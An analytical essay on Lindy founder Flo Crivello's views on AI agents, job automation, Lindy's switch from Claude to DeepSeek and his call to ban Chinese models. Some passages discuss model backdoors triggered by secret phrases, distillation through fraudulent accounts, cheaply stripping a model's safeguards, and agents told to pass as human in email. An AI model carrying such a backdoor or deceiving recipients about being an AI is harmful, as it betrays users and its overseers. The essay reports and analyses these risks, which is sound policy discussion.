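Most failures at Lindy are unrelated to human extinction. When its support agent sent a customer the "rickrolling" video instead of a tutorial, staff could search the logs, count the earlier cases and add a line to the prompt. One of the Latent Space hosts guessed that the model had learned to produce the link because it appears so often online. If so, the fault came from the model's training, but Lindy's staff could fix it without retraining the model.

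Crivello told the hosts that an agent only needs to be right more often than a person. That standard is reasonable for support tickets, where a company can correct mistakes and improve the agent's average accuracy, but not for a mistake that would kill everyone.

Some harms do begin at the application layer. Crivello said users often don't want the people they email to know an AI is writing. They give the agent its own Google account and tell it to wait before replying so that it seems human. The deception is minor, but it comes from how people use the product, and a safer frontier model wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

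Job loss is much more serious. In March 2023 Crivello wasn't too worried about it for the next five years or so. He argued that human wants are infinite and that people would move on to work only they could do. His example was farming, which he thought had employed about 90 per cent of workers in the early 1900s and now employed about 5 per cent. The American figure for 1900 was closer to 40 per cent. But he said "all bets are off" after AGI.

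By June 2024 he expected AI to automate all knowledge work within five to ten years. This is compatible with the five calm years, which end in 2028, because the automation would be complete between 2029 and 2034. But the farming comparison offers little comfort after that, because farm work declined over generations and many farmers' children found work in offices, the kind of work he expects AI to automate.

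Late in 2024, Crivello said he saw software replace human labour "every day in sales calls". One prospective customer with a team of 12 expected to spend a day or two setting up a Lindy and then have to decide what to do with the team. Crivello told the story to show how large the market was.

Lindy has changed in the same direction. In July 2026 Crivello said that its headcount had been flat for a while and that it had left some positions unfilled, while weekly code changes had tripled in three months. He expected Lindy to be spending more on AI for its own work than on payroll within three to six months.

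Crivello thinks people will keep their jobs as long as the models still make foolish mistakes, but he rejects the idea that a person working with an AI will always outperform the AI alone. In chess, such pairs did better for a while, but then the human players began to make the results worse. He hopes to end up as a board member on a beach in Hawaii, reading reports from the agents that run the company. That future is more attractive to someone who owns much of the company than to its team of 12.

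Losing a job is not extinction, so none of this refutes what Crivello said about P(doom). But the two risks are connected, because an agent that replaces a worker needs the worker's access. No interviewer raised this with him. In July 2026 Crivello recommended that a company use a single agent for as much of its internal work as possible, and he imagined it having access to the bank account, the code and the secret keys. He advised using a different agent for customer support, in case an outsider got at them. This precaution protects the company from outsiders but not from the model itself. If nobody has figured out alignment, as he says, a misaligned model could do far more damage with the keys to thousands of companies than it could in a chat window, and application companies are the ones giving it those keys.

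## Why does Crivello want to ban the Chinese models that Lindy uses?

Since June 2026, most of Lindy's agents have run on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By the end of July, Crivello was calling for the United States to ban it and other leading Chinese models. He thinks these models harm the country, but says Lindy can't give them up alone while its competitors use them.

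### Leaving Claude

In an April 2026 post reproduced in MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East*, Crivello wrote that cutting the cost of running models by a factor of two to five would be "transformative" for Lindy. The largest bill came from Anthropic, and he said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that it exceeded the pay of Lindy's two dozen or so employees.

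According to Škvorc, the engineers chose a replacement by replaying real tasks on several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, and trying the same model with different hosting companies. The scores varied by host, perhaps because some hosts were running compressed copies. A certificate or test result for "DeepSeek" is therefore of little use unless it also names the host.

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did well on the replayed tasks, so Lindy gave it to a small group of users. Lindy dropped it after one of them reported that their assistant seemed to have had "brain surgery overnight".

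DeepSeek did best on the work Lindy cared about, and Lindy's prompt-optimization loop raised its scores to roughly match the old setup. Lindy then gave it to a few users, including its own staff, who complain quickly and in detail. The engineers moved more traffic to it while they watched live tests and checked whether people kept using the product. Škvorc recommends collecting at least a few weeks of such usage data, because disappointed users may leave without complaining. But the migration began in May and Škvorc's account is dated 9 June, so Lindy had at most a little over five weeks of data, and less at full traffic.

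The model runs on Atlas Cloud. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*, Atlas Cloud is a US company and the servers are in the US, so Lindy doesn't have to send customers' email to DeepSeek in China.

Crivello announced that Lindy had moved "100%" of its traffic, while Škvorc writes that it moved "most" of its agent traffic. Both statements can be true if Crivello meant only the traffic Lindy had chosen to move, all of which did move. Anthropic's Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or a task needs a stronger model.

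The savings figures are harder to reconcile. Crivello told NPR that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper, which matches Škvorc's figure of 90 per cent. In July he told The Cognitive Revolution that it was a hundred times cheaper than Sonnet 4.6, or fifty times once he allowed for worse caching. A \$50,000 bill would fall to \$5,000 if DeepSeek were ten times cheaper and to \$1,000 if it were fifty times cheaper.

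The larger figures seem to be based on prices for the same amount of text, while Škvorc's is based on what Lindy paid before and after for the traffic it moved. DeepSeek often takes more turns to finish a task, as Crivello acknowledged, which offsets some of its price advantage. Some of the old traffic had also run on Google's models instead of Claude. Škvorc's 90 per cent is the better guide to what Lindy saved, although the whole bill fell by less. If a tenth of the old spending had stayed with Claude, for example, the total saving would have been 81 per cent.

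### The case for a ban

Crivello made his case in a blog post in July 2026 and then on The Cognitive Revolution. He said people, including famous venture capitalists, called him a "retard" 50 times for it, while others wrote privately to support him. He objected to Chinese frontier models, whether or not their developers release the weights.

Crivello began with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He said that training a frontier model on human data costs billions of dollars, while copying its abilities from its answers costs hundreds of millions at most. American companies can't copy models this way because the leading labs' terms of service forbid it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). Crivello said he had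 noticed when tuning Lindy's prompts that open models all behave a lot like Claude, and he implied that distillation was the reason.

A US ban would be an odd remedy for this. When Lindy runs downloaded weights on an American server, it doesn't pay DeepSeek for each answer, so DeepSeek would lose little money if Lindy stopped. American makers of open models would gain customers, but Chinese labs could go on distilling and releasing models in other countries.

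Crivello's second argument was that Chinese models are "the greatest instrument of foreign propaganda on American soil ever". When he asked his own product what happened at Tiananmen, it refused to answer. He pointed out that America had restricted foreign influence before, in its radio laws and over TikTok. The refusal is good evidence of censorship, but a slanted news summary would be more worrying because a user might not notice the slant.

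These models also work as agents, and Crivello doesn't want the Chinese Communist Party to "run chunks of the American economy". He worried that a model might contain a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes the model obey anyone who knows the phrase. Officials share this fear, though nobody has produced solid evidence of such a backdoor, according to Semafor.

Finally, Crivello would want to protect American AI companies even if the Chinese ones competed fairly and built better models. He compared AI to manufacturing, and he thinks America weakened its security by letting manufacturing decline. He admitted that this is protectionism, which is an unusual position for a libertarian.

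### A rule for everyone

Crivello said he was arguing against his own interests, because Lindy depends on very cheap models. But he said "I cannot not adopt these models" while competitors can use them, so he wants a law that stops everyone at once.

Suppose an assistant costs \$50 a month per customer to run on Claude and \$5 on DeepSeek. If every company uses Claude, they all have to charge more than \$50. A company that switches to DeepSeek can charge \$30, make a good profit and take the others' customers. Once they have all switched, a company that goes back to Claude on its own must either charge far more than its competitors or lose at least \$20 a month on each customer. A ban on DeepSeek would raise every company's cost back to \$50.

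This explains why Crivello can use DeepSeek and sincerely want to ban it, much as a person can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. But it is a coordination problem only for founders who share his worry. For other founders and their customers, a ban would just raise costs. Crivello said that as a business owner he has little reason to care, since few users ask about Tiananmen, but that he is concerned "as a citizen".

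There is decent evidence for the competitive pressure. Crivello told NPR that every founder he knows in AI has switched to Chinese models or is thinking about it. DeepSeek's share of use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, rose from about 9 per cent to nearly 20 per cent in the first half of 2026. Crivello called the cost "a matter of survival for the business", according to The Decoder, and said he would return to Anthropic if it cut its prices. But not every startup faces the same pressure. Jon Gordner, who runs the startup Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth two or three extra weeks of fixing its mistakes.

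The pressure to use Chinese models may also be easing at Lindy. In July Crivello was reconsidering DeepSeek because Teammate needs a stronger model, and he said the strongest Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, were "not that much cheaper" than Sonnet or Opus. If Lindy moved up to Kimi K3, it could probably give up Chinese models at a modest cost, and the coordination problem would be a much weaker excuse for using them.

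Competition may force Lindy to use DeepSeek, but it doesn't excuse Crivello for advertising the switch. If he wanted fewer American companies to use these models, he could have switched quietly. Instead, he posted about it, and the post spread widely. A July CNBC article that Slashdot excerpted listed him among the executives "publicly touting" Chinese models as a way to cut costs. Lindy also published Škvorc's account of how to make the switch, with an invitation to apply for jobs.

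### Labenz's objections

Labenz disagreed with the ban, first on grounds of fairness. American labs had trained on every piece of human writing they could find, presumably including China's, without asking anyone. They also refuse to sell Claude in China and lobby to keep advanced chips out. So it seemed strange to him to treat Anthropic's consent as the one that mattered. He thought Anthropic was free to block distillation, but didn't see why the state should punish it.

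Crivello replied that he *wants* China to be at a disadvantage, because he doesn't want it to win the race to ASI. He also compared distillation to copying a drug. The raw knowledge is open to every company, but turning it into a product is very expensive, and without patents there would be cheap drugs but "no new drug ever". He said suing wouldn't help, because he had learned at Uber that American companies can hardly ever get justice from Chinese companies in court.

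Crivello's comparison with drugs is a good one for incentives, but unlike his ban, a patent expires and requires its owner to publish how the invention works. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has proposed the opposite policy, as Willison (2026) noted in July. Congress would declare that training on collected data is legal and stop American labs from forbidding distillation in their terms of service. American makers of open models could then distill those labs' models, as Chinese makers do. This would address Crivello's complaint about unfair competition, but not his worry that nobody will pay for the next model if everyone can copy it.

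Labenz then pointed out that the frontier labs were doing fine. Crivello said "that's fair" and called protectionism the weakest of his four points. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune in August that Anthropic was on course for 65 billion dollars in annual revenue, which makes it hard to argue that cheap Chinese models are depriving it of revenue.

Crivello and Labenz also discussed whether Chinese models could be made safe enough to use. Labenz said that an American host can keep running downloaded weights whatever DeepSeek does, and that researchers are getting better at finding hidden behaviour inside models. He suggested audits and compulsory insurance instead of a ban. A company running on DeepSeek might pay a higher premium than one running on Claude, to cover the unknowns.

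"I would be down," said Crivello, but he asked who would do the work. Cleaning up a Chinese model benefits the whole country, while the company that pays for it gains almost nothing. He also said that researchers still don't know what is inside these models. Insurance has another weakness, which neither of them mentioned. An insurer can price a leak of customers' email because customers will sue over it, but nobody will sue Lindy over a slightly slanted paragraph about Taiwan.

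Labenz's last objection was diplomatic. He had just spent two weeks in China and thought the US and China might one day need to agree to slow AI down. A ban would hurt China less than the chip controls do, but it would be one more insult, and he feared that pride could stop a government from making a deal in its own interest. The rest of the world would keep using the models anyway.

Crivello answered that countries with vicious disagreements still reach agreements, and that this ship had sailed. Events since then mildly favour him. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that China criticised a US order against DeepSeek in October, but that the two governments were still discussing AI and had made some progress on a system for notifying each other of security incidents. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026)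 reported in November that President Trump was about to meet President Xi for the third time that year. So restrictions don't stop the two sides from talking. However, Labenz had in mind an agreement to slow down, which would demand far more trust than a notification system.

### An "FAA for AI"

Crivello had asked for a "sweeping ban" on US soil, but during the exchange about audits he said he would accept a rule against Chinese models that nobody had retrained and "sanitized". A new agency would decide which models were fit for use, running a set of tests to check that each was "representative of American interests". He called it an FAA for AI, after the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

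A licence of this kind would give Atlas Cloud or Lindy a reason to fund the clean-up of DeepSeek, because they could use the model only after someone had done that work. The clean-up also looks technically possible, at least for censorship, since Semafor reported on research that had removed censorship from Chinese models.

It would be hard to decide what counts as a pass. The FAA can test whether a wing breaks under a given load, but "American interests" can't be measured that way. Officials who decide which political answers a model may give would also have a power that libertarians usually fear. Testing only for backdoors and refusals to state plain facts would avoid much of this. The agency would also have to certify each hosted version separately, given what Lindy found when it compared hosts.

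### Is this Anthropic's position?

Crivello said his position was "exactly the same" as Anthropic's, and that he had published his first. The comparison holds only in part.

In late July the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models, after Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter opposing restrictions, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then published his own statement.

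In it, Anthropic backs a crackdown on large-scale distillation, as Crivello does. But Amodei writes that he doesn't consider it useful to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, as Crivello wants to. He has two fears, and thinks such a ban addresses neither. One is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which doesn't depend on which model an American startup uses. The other is that criminals or terrorists will misuse a powerful model, and they are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He adds that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". Crivello knew they differed on this, and said he could make the protectionist argument even though Anthropic couldn't.

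Amodei would rather restrict chips and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. This is close to Crivello's agency, but, importantly, the tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment dangers and apply to American models too. Amodei also thinks the testing would have to be global, with China's agreement, which somewhat supports Labenz's worry about insults.

### Open weights and existential risk

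Crivello's case for the ban has little to do with human extinction. In 2023 he wanted companies to stop releasing powerful models for anyone to download, whatever country the models came from. In July 2026 he said "God bless open source" and described himself as "undecided" about open models. He said they might increase existential risk, but that this wasn't the crux of his position.

Crivello also gave an argument against a ban. Many of the "doomers" he knows support open models because free copies take revenue from the frontier labs and so slow them down. Labenz found this argument tempting and wondered whether he should accept "taking a little wind out of the sails" of those companies despite his usual respect for rules.

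Crivello drew the opposite conclusion, that people who want models to keep improving should oppose the Chinese kind of open release. This is hard to reconcile with his claim a few minutes earlier that AI was in takeoff and nobody had figured out alignment. If that claim is right, faster progress at the frontier is a drawback of the ban, at least until someone figures out alignment. His best defence is the race with China, but Chinese labs that depend on distillation would also slow down if the American models they copy improved more slowly.

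The safety case for restricting open models is about misuse, and it has become stronger since the interview. In September 2026 an American developer found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Both facts come from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, which also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not have prevented those attacks. Stopping the release of the weights, which Crivello proposed in 2023, might have, but no American law can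 make a Chinese company withhold them.

### What Washington has done

As of late 2026, American companies may still use Chinese models, but the government has restricted its own use. A Department of Homeland Security order, dated late July but made public only on 19 October, tells federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, along with any outside product developed using it. Under that wording, Lindy couldn't sell these agencies an assistant that runs on DeepSeek. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that the order doesn't apply to private computers, but *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) reported that it might influence what private companies choose.

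Congress is considering wider rules of the same kind. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop the whole federal government from buying software built on Chinese models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose the same ban on the Pentagon and extend it to models derived from Chinese ones, so that nobody could get around it by retraining and renaming a model. As written, that section seems to rule out the sanitized models that Crivello would allow. Neither measure had become law by mid-October.

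Anthropic has made distillation harder without waiting for a law. Zhou reports that the company said in October its new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract. If the safeguards keep working, they weaken Crivello's argument about unfair competition, at least for future models.

The November House report comes closest to his view. Its sponsors, Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, spent seven months looking at how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. They share Crivello's concerns about distillation and Chinese influence, and also worry that China may restrict access to its best models once American companies depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate terms. Labenz was right that nobody can take back weights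 a company has already downloaded, but the company could still lose access to the next version.

Lindy could switch to another model fairly easily, but finding one as cheap would be harder. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen recommend an American open-weight programme and would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The programme could eventually give Lindy a cheap alternative, but the limits would still let it use DeepSeek to schedule a private customer's meetings.
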